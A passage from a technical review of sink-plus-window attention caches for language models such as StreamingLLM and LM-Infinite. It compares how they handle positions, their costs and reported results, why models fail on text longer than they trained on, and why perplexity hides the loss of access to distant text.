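| StreamingLLM | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| LM-Infinite | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In models with RoPE, a key's rotation depends on its position, so renumbering affects how the software stores keys. Token 8 is at position 7 when it arrives, then at 6, 5 and 4 as tokens 9, 10 and 11 come in, and token 12 pushes it out. A key stored after rotation would keep the angle for position 7, which would be wrong one step later. StreamingLLM therefore stores keys before rotation and rotates them at each step for their current positions. Values don't need this because RoPE doesn't rotate them.

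Software can also store rotated keys and correct them later, since rotating a key back by the right angle moves it to an earlier position. *KVCache Token Eviction Algorithm*, part of the documentation for Intel's model-running toolkit OpenVINO, describes an option that does this after each deletion. The option is off by default and, according to the documentation, may reduce accuracy in models with other variants of RoPE.

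ALiBi is simpler because it doesn't modify the keys. StreamingLLM computes ALiBi's penalty from the renumbered distance, so token 0's attention score drops by 7*m* instead of 9*m* in the example. The difference matters more on long text. At token 1,000,000, the true distance would give the sink a penalty of 1,000,000*m*, and softmax would reduce its weight to practically zero, so the model would behave as though the sink were no longer in the cache.

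### Capping the distance instead

Han and colleagues keep true positions in LM-Infinite but replace every distance *d* with min(*d*, *L*), where *L* is the length of the texts the model trained on. They also set the window to *L*, so the cap affects only the starting tokens. For RoPE, the software computes scores for recent tokens as usual. For the starting tokens, it leaves the keys unrotated and rotates the query to position *L*, so each is at a distance of exactly *L*. The stored keys of recent tokens need no new rotation as the window moves. For ALiBi, the software limits the penalty to *mL*.

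With only a few sinks, StreamingLLM and LM-Infinite give almost the same result. At token 100,000 in Llama-2, which has a training length of 4,096, StreamingLLM with a 4+4092 cache places the four sinks at distances 4,095, 4,094, 4,093 and 4,092, while LM-Infinite places them all at 4,096. With a 4+1020 cache, StreamingLLM's sinks are only about 1,020 positions away. StreamingLLM also preserves the order of the initial tokens, which LM-Infinite's distance ceiling erases. Losing that order hardly matters for four tokens whose content is irrelevant, but it might for hundreds.

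Han and colleagues point out that StreamingLLM reads text one token at a time, and say this limits it to 4 million tokens, compared with 200 million for their own method. The limit comes from the implementation rather than from renumbering. Once the cache is full, the renumbered distance from any new token to sink *j* is always *s* + *r* − 1 − *j*, so software could compute it for a whole text in one pass.

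### Four procedures that look alike

Several ways of limiting a model to recent text have similar names but very different results. A plain window is the algorithm above with *s* = 0, so it deletes the sink tokens along with other old tokens, while sink-plus-window keeps them. Neither method recalculates stored values.

Truncation cuts out part of the text before the model runs, and the model processes the rest as though it were complete. It applies ordinary full attention to the remaining tokens, the first of which can serve as the sink. Han and colleagues use a version that keeps only the most recent tokens. If the model then writes a long output, the text reaches the limit again, and the software must cut it and process the remainder from scratch.

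Recomputing the window is an extreme form of truncation that reruns the model on the last *L* tokens for every new token. Xiao and colleagues compared it with full attention and both kinds of window on the 65,000-token book, using Llama-2-13B. In the table, *T* is the length of the text and *L* is the number of visible tokens. The table shows how the computation grows, leaving out constant factors.

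| Procedure | Attention cost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | *T*² | 5,641 |
| Plain window | *TL* | 5,158 |
| Sink-plus-window | *TL* | 5.40 |
| Recomputing the window | *TL*² | 5.43 |

With 1,024 visible tokens, a sink-plus-window cache computes 1,024 query-key pairs per head for each new token. Recomputing the window each time takes 524,800 pairs and gives almost the same perplexity in next-word prediction.

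Truncation requires an amount of computation between these two, depending on how often the software cuts the text. Han and colleagues had models generate 10,000 tokens of scientific papers and compared the output with the originals using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. With similar computation, LM-Infinite scored about 5 points higher than truncation. It reached a similar score with less than a quarter of the computation truncation used.

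### How many sinks, how long a window

Four initial tokens are usually enough to keep a model stable, and keeping more does little harm up to a point. Han and colleagues tested different numbers of initial tokens on papers 16,000 tokens long. The table lists the average negative log-probabilities they report and the perplexities calculated from them.

| Starting tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
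|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average negative log-probability | 6.43 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.81 | 4.96 |
| Perplexity | 620 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 143 |

The rise beyond 100 probably comes from LM-Infinite's design. Its window already fills the training length, so 2,000 extra tokens take the model well past that length. The ceiling also puts all 2,000 at the same distance, so the position encoding gives the model no information about their order.

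Xiao and colleagues had good results with 1,750 initial tokens in a cache that preserved token order and stayed within the training length. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on six question-answering and summarization tasks from LongBench, a long-document benchmark. A 4+3496 cache did worse on all six than truncating the text to its first and last 1,750 tokens. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, it scored 11.6 against 18.7 for truncation. A 1750+1750 cache scored 18.2 there and came within one point of truncation on every task. Xiao and colleagues attribute the 4+3496 cache's lower scores to losing the start of the prompt. Four tokens are enough for the sink, but *s* should also cover any initial instructions that the model must still follow later.

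A longer window seems an obvious improvement, but the perplexities that Xiao and colleagues measured on 400,000 tokens of books don't bear this out.

| Cache | Llama-2-7B | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4+252 | – | 13.61 | 14.12 | 13.17 |
| 4+508 | 9.73 | 12.84 | 14.25 | 12.52 |
| 4+1020 | 9.32 | 12.34 | 14.33 | 12.08 |
| 4+2044 | 9.08 | 12.84 | 14.99 | 12.09 |
| 4+4092 | 9.59 | – | – | – |

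The last figure in each column is for a cache as long as the model's training texts. Llama-2 did best with half that length, MPT with the smallest cache, and Pythia gained nothing from the final doubling. Falcon's last figure is doubtful, because the same 4+2044 setting gave 12.12 in the experiment on the number of sinks. If 12.12 is right, Falcon kept improving. The differences are modest, and Llama-2 was only about 6% worse at full length than at half. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models may not make full use of the text in the cache.

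The effect was larger in a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to 32,000 tokens. On questions whose answers lay 460 tokens back, well inside even the smallest cache, its accuracy fell steadily from 85.8% with a 4+2044 cache to 77.7% with a 4+16380 cache.

A window can also be too short for the task, and perplexity may not show this. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B school mathematics problems, with five worked examples in the prompt. The model solved 2.7% with a 4+60 cache, 41.9% with 4+252 and 49.2% with 4+508, against 50.8% with full attention. A sensible window is long enough to hold what the task needs but stays within the training length. Tests on that task are a better guide to window size than perplexity on books.

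### Measured speed and memory

The most quoted figure, a speedup of up to 22.2 times per token, comes from Xiao and colleagues' comparison of StreamingLLM with recomputing the window. They tested Llama-2-7B and 13B on a single NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. Time per token grew linearly with cache size for StreamingLLM and quadratically for recomputation, while both used about the same amount of memory. The speedup is far smaller than the 512-fold difference in attention pairs at 1,024 tokens, probably because a graphics processor can handle a whole window in parallel. The figure doesn't measure the gain over full attention, which Xiao and colleagues left out of this test because its predictions on long text were too poor.

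Han and colleagues did compare their method with full attention, using Llama-2-7B on 100 papers of 32,000 tokens each.

| Measure | Full attention | LM-Infinite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one paper | 48.19 s | 15.26 s | 3.2 |
| Generating one token | 7.34 s | 2.70 s | 2.7 |
| Memory | 33.2 GB | 4.41 GB | 7.5 |

The times are very long for a model of this size. The full model did not fit into the processor's 80 GB of memory during generation, so Han and colleagues ran both versions with memory-saving software and modified code. The speed ratios may therefore differ in an ordinary installation. The memory ratio is easier to generalize because a text of 32,000 tokens is almost eight times as long as the 4,096-token window.

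For each token, Llama-2-7B stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each in each of its 32 layers, for a total of 262,144 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is half a megabyte per token. A 4+1020 cache therefore takes about half a gigabyte, whereas a full cache takes about 16 gigabytes at 32,768 tokens and almost 500 gigabytes at a million.

In August 2026, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues measured speed and memory on texts from 128 to 256,000 tokens. Full attention slowed down beyond about 1,000 tokens, while sink-plus-window's speed stayed roughly flat, with 4+60 faster than 4+508. Both settings were faster than linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size. Full attention's memory grew in proportion to the length of the text. Their test model has four layers and stores 1,024 numbers for each key and each value in every layer, so each token takes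 16 kilobytes. At the longest length, the full cache reaches about 4 gigabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for 4+508.

The curves are flat, as expected from the algorithm, but the exact speeds are a poor guide to larger models because the tested model was small. The comparison with linear attention also reflects differences in software as well as method, since the two ran on different attention programs. Linear attention used less memory than the 4+508 cache but more than the 4+60 cache.

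### Support in software

A fixed pattern is easier to add to serving software than most other ways of shrinking the cache. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* that many methods use past attention weights to decide what to delete. FlashAttention, the fast attention program common in production, never writes those weights to main memory. They report that StreamingLLM's fixed rule is the only deletion method in their survey that doesn't need the weights.

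Serving systems such as vLLM divide the cache into blocks of about 16 tokens and can free a block only when it is empty. Methods that delete scattered tokens leave at least one token in almost every block, so they free very little memory. A sliding window largely avoids this because it deletes tokens in order. A cache of 4 sink tokens and 1020 recent tokens would fill 64 blocks if packed perfectly, and it needs at most 66 if tokens stay in their original blocks.

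Developers adopted the method quickly. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 post from the group behind StreamingLLM, it reached Intel's Extension for Transformers in October 2023, Hugging Face's Transformers library in December 2023, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM in January 2024. The post's code sample sets a window size of 1,020 and a sink size of 4, but it subtracts the sinks from the window, so it keeps 1,020 tokens in total, not the 1,024 of a 4+1020 cache. Before setting these parameters in a library, it helps to check whether its window size includes the sinks.

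The developer gante (2025), in *[generate] move SinkCache to a custom_generate repo* moved Hugging Face's deprecated sink cache out of the core library, a change that took effect in June 2025. Users can still load the code from Hugging Face's separate *sink_cache* repository, which needs Transformers 4.52 or later.

OpenVINO offers a related cache that is only partly fixed. By default, it holds 672 tokens: the first 32, the latest 128, and the 512 tokens between them that have received the most attention. It deletes tokens only after the model has read the whole prompt, so a long prompt can still exceed this limit. OpenVINO also requires the protected areas at the start and end to be whole multiples of the cache's block size, so keeping exactly four sinks is possible only with blocks of one, two or four tokens.

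## Why do models fail on longer text, and which causes does the pattern remove?

Without a mask, most trained models fail soon after a text grows longer than the texts they trained on. Meta trained LLaMA-7B on texts of about 2,000 tokens. In tests by Han and colleagues, its perplexity on scientific papers was 3.8 at that length and about 10,000 at twice the length. Beyond the training length, some tokens are further apart than any pair in training, and each new token divides its attention among more tokens than any did in training. *Jet-Long* (2026), a method for lengthening the usable context of RoPE models, attributes their failure to the same two changes. A plain sliding window prevents both but discards the sink. Keeping the sink in view brings the distance problem back, because the sink is the first few tokens, which get further from the newest token as the text grows.

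### Distances that never occurred in training

RoPE rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key at its own speed. A Llama-2 head has 64 pairs. The fastest completes a turn about every six tokens, and the slowest takes about 54,000. In a training text of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn. *CoPE* (2026) counts 29 such pairs out of 64, which matches Llama-3's slower rotations and training texts of 8,192 tokens. On longer text, these slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training.

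Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, write the score of a query and a key at distance *m* as a sum of waves. In slightly simpler notation:

```
score(m) = Σ_n a_n · cos(m·ω_n + φ_n)
```

The speeds ω are the same for all tokens, while the content of the query and key sets the heights *a* and starting angles φ. Distance alone can therefore change which of two keys scores higher. In one illustration, the key "France" scores higher than "chair" for a "country" query at distance zero, but lower further away. Training can make such reversals rare at distances that occur in the data, but it has no influence at other distances.

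One example is *LeRoPE* (2026), a RoPE variant in which the model learns its rotation speeds. The group of pairs with the largest effect adds a wave to the attention score, with a period of about 2.2 training lengths. Within the training length, the wave is negative or close to zero, which keeps the scores of distant keys low. At about 1.1 training lengths it turns positive, and keys that should score low start to score high. Unless its positions are adjusted, this model fails more abruptly on long text than one with ordinary RoPE.

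Han and colleagues make a more general argument in their Theorem 1. They prove that the largest score at distances up to *n* satisfies

```
max |score|  ≥  (α(n)/2)^(1/(2r)) · ε/(4e)
```

Here α(n) is the number of groups of distances that the model can tell apart, meaning that their scores differ by more than a threshold ε in mean square. The pseudo-dimension *r* measures how varied the score functions for different distances can be. The theorem assumes that *r* is finite and that α(n) grows without limit. The proof is essentially a counting argument. Only a limited number of functions of bounded size and variety can differ from one another by more than ε, so a model that distinguishes ever more distances needs ever larger scores. The formal statement needs a small correction. It defines α(n) as the number of groups in any division of the distances into groups whose members score alike.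 Putting each distance in its own group always meets that condition, so α(n) must be the smallest such number.

The theorem fits ALiBi well, because the penalty sends the scores to minus infinity as distance grows. It fits RoPE badly, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so for given queries and keys the score cannot exceed the sum of the wave heights at any distance. A RoPE model therefore violates the assumption that α(n) grows without limit. Even if the assumption held, the bound would be weak. Han and colleagues put *r* at no more than twice the number of dimensions, or 256 for a Llama-2 head. With *r* that large, going from two distinguishable groups of distances to a million raises the bound by less than 3%.

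Even so, Han and colleagues measured a real effect in Llama-2, where the largest scores rose well above their usual level once the text passed 4,096 tokens. Combinations of angles that the model never saw in training explain this better than the theorem does. The scores leave the range that the rest of the network learned to handle, but they do not grow without bound.

### More tokens than softmax can separate

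The second cause, which does not depend on distance, is that a head spreads its attention more widely as the text gets longer. Entropy measures this spread. It is zero when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln *n* nats, when *n* tokens share the weight equally. Han and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that entropy must grow with length if the scores are bounded. The entropy equals the logarithm of the softmax total minus the weighted average score. That total is at least *n* times *e* to the lowest score, and the average is at most the highest score. If δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the entropy is therefore at least ln *n* − δ, and no single weight can exceed *e*^δ/*n*.

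How much this matters depends on δ. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports an average δ of 5.69 across heads in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The table applies this average to three different counts of visible tokens.

| Visible tokens | Highest possible entropy | Lowest possible entropy | Largest possible weight |
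|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 1.24 | 28.9% |
| 4,096 | 8.32 | 2.63 | 7.2% |
| 131,072 | 11.78 | 6.09 | 0.23% |

At 131,072 tokens, an average head cannot give any token more than 0.25% of its attention, however relevant that token is. Heads differ a great deal, though. The widest gap between a head's attention scores in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and for such a head the limit would only take effect beyond 2.6 million tokens. Veličković and colleagues prove that every softmax head must eventually spread out its attention if the vocabulary is finite, because the scores then stay bounded at every length, but this may only happen at lengths beyond any practical text.

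Longer text also weakens the sink. In the earlier example, a sink with a score of 8 held 74.5% of the weight against 1,020 tokens with a score of 0. Against 131,071 such tokens, it would hold 2.2%. The rest would go to irrelevant tokens, so a model with full attention can lose most of the benefit of its sink even though the sink remains visible.

Veličković and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of items by training a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Sets have no order, so distance cannot affect the result. Accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Sharpening the softmax according to its entropy raised accuracy on 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

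The mask completely removes one cause of failure, the spread of attention over more tokens as the text grows. Each token attends to at most *s* sink tokens and *r* recent tokens, so entropy cannot exceed ln(*s* + *r*). With a 4+1020 cache, that limit is 6.93 nats at both token 1,024 and token 1,000,000. The model also attended to this many tokens in training, at position 1,024 of every long enough text. Veličković and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover local attention, but warn that a head can fail whenever it attends to more items than it did in training. A window no longer than the training length does not exceed that number.

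### Does the theory of sparse attention cover a fixed window?

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) study α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. They prove that if at most *k* tokens keep a nonzero weight, entropy grows no faster than log *k*, the model can keep certain long texts distinct where softmax merges them, and the number of paths along which training signals flow through *L* layers grows as *k*^*L* instead of *n*^*L*. These results are for α-entmax, and applying them to softmax inside a fixed window, with *k* = *s* + *r*, is an inference that holds only in part.

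The entropy result carries over without any theorem, since softmax over *k* tokens cannot have more entropy than ln *k*.

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a text with the same text plus a repeat of its last token. They proved that the model's final vectors for the two become arbitrarily similar as the text grows, provided that position information fades with distance. One more token matters less and less because every weight shrinks. They saw a symptom of this in Gemini 1.5, Google's leading model at the time. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

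With the mask, attention weights do not shrink with length, so this kind of merging stops. However, the mask causes another kind, which is exact. Each layer can carry information at most one window back, so the prediction depends only on the sinks and the tokens that the stacked layers can reach. Llama-2-7B with a 4+1020 cache reaches back about 32,600 tokens. Texts that differ only between the sinks and that point produce identical predictions. For example, the model's predictions after a row of 50,000 ones and a row of 50,001 would be the same at any numerical precision.

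The path count also falls, from at most 131,072^32 to at most 1,024^32 for a 32-layer model reading 131,072 tokens. Having fewer paths helps in α-entmax because it removes the ones through low-scoring tokens, so the signal from a relevant token has less competition. A fixed mask removes paths by token age instead, so a relevant token beyond the reach of the layers has no path left, and its already weak signal is lost completely.

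Windows have one more theoretical advantage that the sink cancels. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that over-mixing occurs under any mask that lets one token influence all the others, and that its bound on over-mixing loosens when the first token's influence needs more steps to reach the last token. With a plain window of 1,020 tokens, that influence needs 129 steps to cross a text of 131,072 tokens. With a sink, every token sees the first one, so it needs only one step. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a plain window only delays the concentration of influence on the first token, and that a visible prefix concentrates it on the whole prefix. Both analyses leave out the direct connections that carry a token's own vector forward, so real models should converge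 more slowly than the theory suggests.

There is also evidence that limiting the number of tokens a model attends to is not enough alone to prevent failures on longer text. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models on inputs of 64 tokens, with a softmax over only the 32 highest-scoring tokens. On a recall task with inputs four times as long, these models were right 6.2% of the time, while models with ordinary softmax were right 100% of the time. On a sequence-reversal task, the top-32 models were right 57.0% of the time and the ordinary softmax models 0%.

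### How far information travels through the layers

The reach of stacked layers can cause failures. In *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) define a model's theoretical receptive field as its window size times its number of layers, which is the furthest that information can travel. They also measure an empirical receptive field, the number of recent tokens that account for 99% of the prediction's sensitivity to its input. To see which one matters, they trained 12-layer models on texts of 512 tokens with plain windows of different sizes.

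| Window | Theoretical field | Empirical field | Perplexity at 512 tokens | At 1,024 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 480 | under 512 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| 100 | 1,200 | under 512 | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 768 | 6.77 | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| 160 | 1,920 | 1,024 | 6.41 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| 320 | 3,840 | 1,536 | 6.04 | 178 | 202 |

The model with a window of 320 did best at the training length and worst beyond it. Its attention never covered an unfamiliar number of tokens, and it used no position encoding, so neither of the two main causes of failure applies. Chi and colleagues conclude that a model extrapolates if its training texts cover its empirical field. When they trained the model with a window of 160 on texts of 1,024 tokens instead, its perplexity stayed at 6.2 up to 8,192 tokens.

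Their explanation is persuasive but incomplete, since these windows had no sinks and lost the first token as they slid forward. The models may also have learned to infer position from the mask. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) reports signs of this in a model without position encoding, trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its accuracy on retrieval tasks rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at the training length but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000 tokens. Over the same period, a small network could predict a token's absolute position from the model's vectors increasingly accurately.

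Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023) propose a simpler test in *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*. They raise *e* to the power of the position bias at each distance and add up the results. If the sum stays finite however long the text, the attention output stays close to that of a window, and they conclude that the model will extrapolate. ALiBi passes this test. With its smallest usual slope of 1/256, all but 1% of the sum comes from the last 1,179 tokens, and with a slope of 1/2, from the last 10. But any window also passes, including the windows of 160 and 320 that failed in Chi and colleagues' experiment. The test applies to one layer at a time and doesn't account for what layers pass to each other.

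For Llama-2-7B with a 4+1020 cache, the theoretical receptive field is about eight times the training length, so theory does not guarantee that the model stays stable. It is stable anyway, which suggests, on Chi and colleagues' account, that its empirical receptive field is much shorter.

### Separating the causes

Han and colleagues tested the causes separately by running LLaMA-7B on papers of up to 8,000 tokens. They switched off the mask, the distance ceiling or both, and also tested a plain window.

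| Version | Number of tokens in view | Distances | First tokens | Result beyond the training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | grows | grow | kept | fails at once |
| Mask only | limited | grow, to the first tokens | kept | fails at once |
| Ceiling only | grows | limited | kept | gets steadily worse |
| Plain window | limited | limited | lost | second-worst of the five |
| Mask and ceiling | limited | limited | kept | roughly stable |

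The most surprising row is the mask alone, where the model fails as abruptly as it does with no mask, even though only the few initial tokens lie at unfamiliar distances and everything else in view is recent. The sink probably depends on its key pointing in the same direction as most queries. A rotation through an untrained angle can destroy that alignment, and the sink's weight then moves to the other tokens, as it does when a plain window drops the sink. With the ceiling alone, the model fails more gradually, which fits a cause that grows with the logarithm of length.

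Han and colleagues ran this test on one model and one kind of text, but a later experiment with another architecture gave the same result. Hu and colleagues trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens and tested whether they could find a fact in longer ones. One design, HiLS, lets each query attend to a fixed number of text blocks that it selects by content. With RoPE, HiLS found the fact every time at 8,000 tokens and never at 16,000, although each query still attended to the same number of blocks. YaRN, a method that slows the rotations and sharpens attention without retraining, raised accuracy to 100% at 16,000 tokens and 71% at 128,000. A model with full attention and HoPE, an encoding that drops the slow rotations, declined gradually, from 99% at 16,000 tokens to 75% at 32,000 and zero at 128,000. HiLS with HoPE still scored 99% at 512,000.

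The mask therefore limits how many tokens the model attends to and keeps the sink, but the growing distance to the sink also requires a change to how positions are handled. LM-Infinite's distance ceiling and StreamingLLM's position renumbering are two such changes. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) describes another, in which the rotation angles repeat after every window length. With this method, models trained on 768 tokens kept a nearly flat perplexity up to 16,000 tokens.

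None of these fixes helps a model find distant information. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that YaRN and cutting the text to the training length both keep perplexity stable on texts up to twice that length, but neither retrieves information far from the question. Hu and colleagues found that NSA, another design with a fixed attention budget, also stays stable on longer text but retrieves poorly. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, its entropy changed by only 0.3 nats on average, compared with 2.6 for full attention. But its accuracy at finding a single fact fell from 89% at 8,000 tokens to 25% at 32,000, as the block with the answer ranked first less and less often.

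## How well do pretrained models hold up on longer text with the pattern?

With the mask and either position fix, models trained on texts of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens predict the next word about as well at 32,000 tokens as at their training length. Han et al. and Xiao et al. showed this in 2023 on the open models of the time. The result is solid, but the headline figures of 4 million and 200 million tokens overstate what it implies about long text.

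### Scientific papers up to 32,000 tokens

Han and colleagues tested four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters each on scientific papers and on web text gathered through Reddit. LLaMA-7B and GPT-J-6B were trained on texts of 2,000 tokens, while Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B were trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. The table gives perplexity on the scientific papers, measured around each position.

| Model | Version | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
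|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | unmodified | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8,500 | no valid output | no valid output |
| | LM-Infinite | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | unmodified | 3.8 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 68,000 | 49,000 |
| | LM-Infinite | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | unmodified | 3.9 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 280 |
| | LM-Infinite | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| MPT-7B | unmodified | 5.5 | 250 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
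| | LM-Infinite | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| MPT-7B-Storywriter | fine-tuned | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

With the pattern, Llama-2's perplexity at 8,000 tokens falls from 8,500 to 3.3, a gap too large for any plausible flaw in the test to explain. The smaller differences are less reliable. At 2,000 tokens, a 4,096-token window hides nothing and no distance reaches the ceiling, so both Llama-2 rows should agree, yet their perplexities are 3.4 and 4.3. Something else in the test must differ, perhaps the sample of papers. LLaMA's perplexity of 1.0 at 32,000 tokens would mean it predicted nearly every token with certainty, which is implausible for scientific prose. Han and colleagues warn that few documents reach the longest lengths, so a single repetitive document could explain that score.

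MPT-7B-Storywriter is the most informative comparison because it is the same model fine-tuned on texts of up to 65,000 tokens. From 4,000 tokens on, LM-Infinite's perplexity on papers is 26% to 36% higher than Storywriter's, though Han and colleagues call it only slightly worse. On web text at 16,000 tokens, LM-Infinite's perplexity is 8.9 and Storywriter's is 5.1. At 2,000 tokens, Storywriter has the higher perplexity on both kinds of text, so fine-tuning did not make it better at every length. Its advantage on longer text probably comes at least partly from being able to attend to the whole text.

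The team also had the models continue 100 texts of each kind for 100 tokens, and scored the results against the original continuations using BLEU. On papers, unmodified Llama-2 scored 26.6 after 2,000 tokens and 0.0 at every longer length tested. With LM-Infinite, it scored 26.9 after 2,000 tokens, between 23.6 and 24.8 up to 16,000, and 18.4 after 32,000. MPT-7B with LM-Infinite scored between 12.6 and 20.2, close to Storywriter's range of 14.8 to 21.5. Unmodified MPT-7B scored 0.0 even after 2,000 tokens, where its perplexity was normal and the mask changes nothing, so this baseline probably failed for an unrelated reason.

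In one sample, Llama-2 continued a number theory paper after reading 8,000 tokens of it. The unmodified model produced a string of articles, brackets and stray punctuation. With LM-Infinite, it wrote fluent sentences about the paper's conjecture, though one repeats a symbol in "Galois extensions of F and F".

### Runs of 4 million and 200 million tokens

Xiao and colleagues tested ten models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-2-70B, on 100 books joined end to end. The Llama-2 models could attend to 2,048 tokens at a time and the others to 1,024, about half their training lengths. Perplexity stayed level over 4 million tokens, apart from fluctuations at the boundaries between books.

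Han and colleagues made a 200-million-token text by joining randomly drawn papers, with repeats. With the pattern, Llama-2's loss stayed level throughout the 20-hour run on one graphics processor. The reference line in their plot is the loss of unmodified Llama-2 at 8,000 tokens, where that model already fails, so only the flatness of the curve is informative.

Both runs are less demanding than their lengths suggest. Because stacked layers have a limited reach, each prediction by Llama-2-7B with a 2,048-token cache depends only on the sinks and roughly the last 65,000 tokens. With LM-Infinite's 4,096-token window, the limit is about 131,000. Past these lengths, a longer text only adds more predictions of the same kind, so a model that is stable at 131,000 tokens will also be stable at 200 million, unless the text becomes harder to predict.

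Xiao and colleagues also simulated a long chat session by joining all the questions and answers of ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part. They fed these to Llama-2 chat models as one stream, with attention limited to 1,024 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting only exact matches as correct.

| Method | 7B, Easy | 7B, Challenge | 13B, Easy | 13B, Challenge | 70B, Easy | 70B, Challenge |
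|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question at a time | 71.3 | 53.2 | 78.2 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 78.5 |
| Stream, plain window | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Stream, sinks and window | 71.3 | 55.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 91.4 | 80.2 |

Full attention ran out of memory. The plain window did far worse than guessing among four options, because the models wrote random text instead of an answer. With sink tokens, models given the questions as one stream matched or beat their scores on separate questions in every column, by up to 2.7 points. The earlier questions still in view may have served as worked examples. But no question depends on any other, so a model can score perfectly without using anything that has left the cache.

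In a second test, StreamEval, each question depends on recent text. The model gets a new question after every ten lines, and the answer is always 20 lines back, about 460 tokens. With sink tokens, accuracy remained reasonable up to nearly 120,000 tokens. Full attention failed at the training length, and the plain window failed as soon as the text exceeded the cache size.

### What perplexity can and cannot show

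Perplexity changes little when a model loses access to distant text. Suppose that one token in a hundred repeats something from text that the mask hides, such as a name from an early chapter. The model gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5 when it sees the whole text, but only 0.01 with the mask. The average negative log-probability then rises by 0.01 × ln 50, or 0.039, which raises perplexity from 6.00 to 6.24. If only one token in a thousand is a repeat like this, perplexity rises to 6.02. A model could therefore lose access to every distant fact in a book, and its perplexity would change by less than the unexplained gap between the two Llama-2 figures at 2,000 tokens.

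Comparison with Xiao and colleagues' baseline cannot reveal such a loss either. Their "oracle baseline" recomputes the window and has no access to older text. StreamingLLM's nearly equal perplexity therefore shows only that keeping old cache entries and four distant sinks does no harm. A comparison with a model that can use the whole book would measure the loss caused by the mask, and among the 2023 experiments only Storywriter comes close to that.

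Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, tested how much a model can achieve with local text. They gave three long-context models 76,000 tokens at a time from 50 books, while Llama-2-7B had to predict each token of the same books from the 4,000 before it. A separate test measured how often the long-context models could find the name of one person's cat in a list of 3,200. The paper uses "perplexity" to mean the average negative log-probability, which the table converts to standard perplexity.

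| Model | Tokens available | Perplexity | Names found |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN-7B-128K | up to 76,000 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | up to 4,000 | 6.9 | not tested |
| LongLoRA-7B-100K | up to 76,000 | 7.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B-200K | up to 76,000 | 7.9 | 38.0% |

Llama-2 had a better perplexity than two of the three models that had 19 times as much text to draw on. The third model had the best perplexity, only 5.5% lower than Llama-2's, but was by far the worst at finding names. Hu, Huang and colleagues conclude that perplexity and long-text understanding do not correlate. Three models are too few to establish that, but they do show that a model can have a good perplexity and still be bad at finding things.

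Other experiments also suggest that good perplexity on long text doesn't show that a model uses distant content well. *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity is less sensitive than a line-finding task to a decline in a model's use of context, and that the two measures rank models differently. *SSA* (2025) removed the window of 128 recent tokens from NSA, the design that stayed stable on longer text but retrieved poorly. This made perplexity on long books much worse, so most of NSA's advantage on that measure came from nearby tokens rather than the distant ones it selects. *RangeSWA* (2026) applied windows without retraining to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage step by step instead of writing it from left to right. Adding short summaries of distant blocks brought perplexity close to that of full attention, but distant parts of the generated text still shared little vocabulary.

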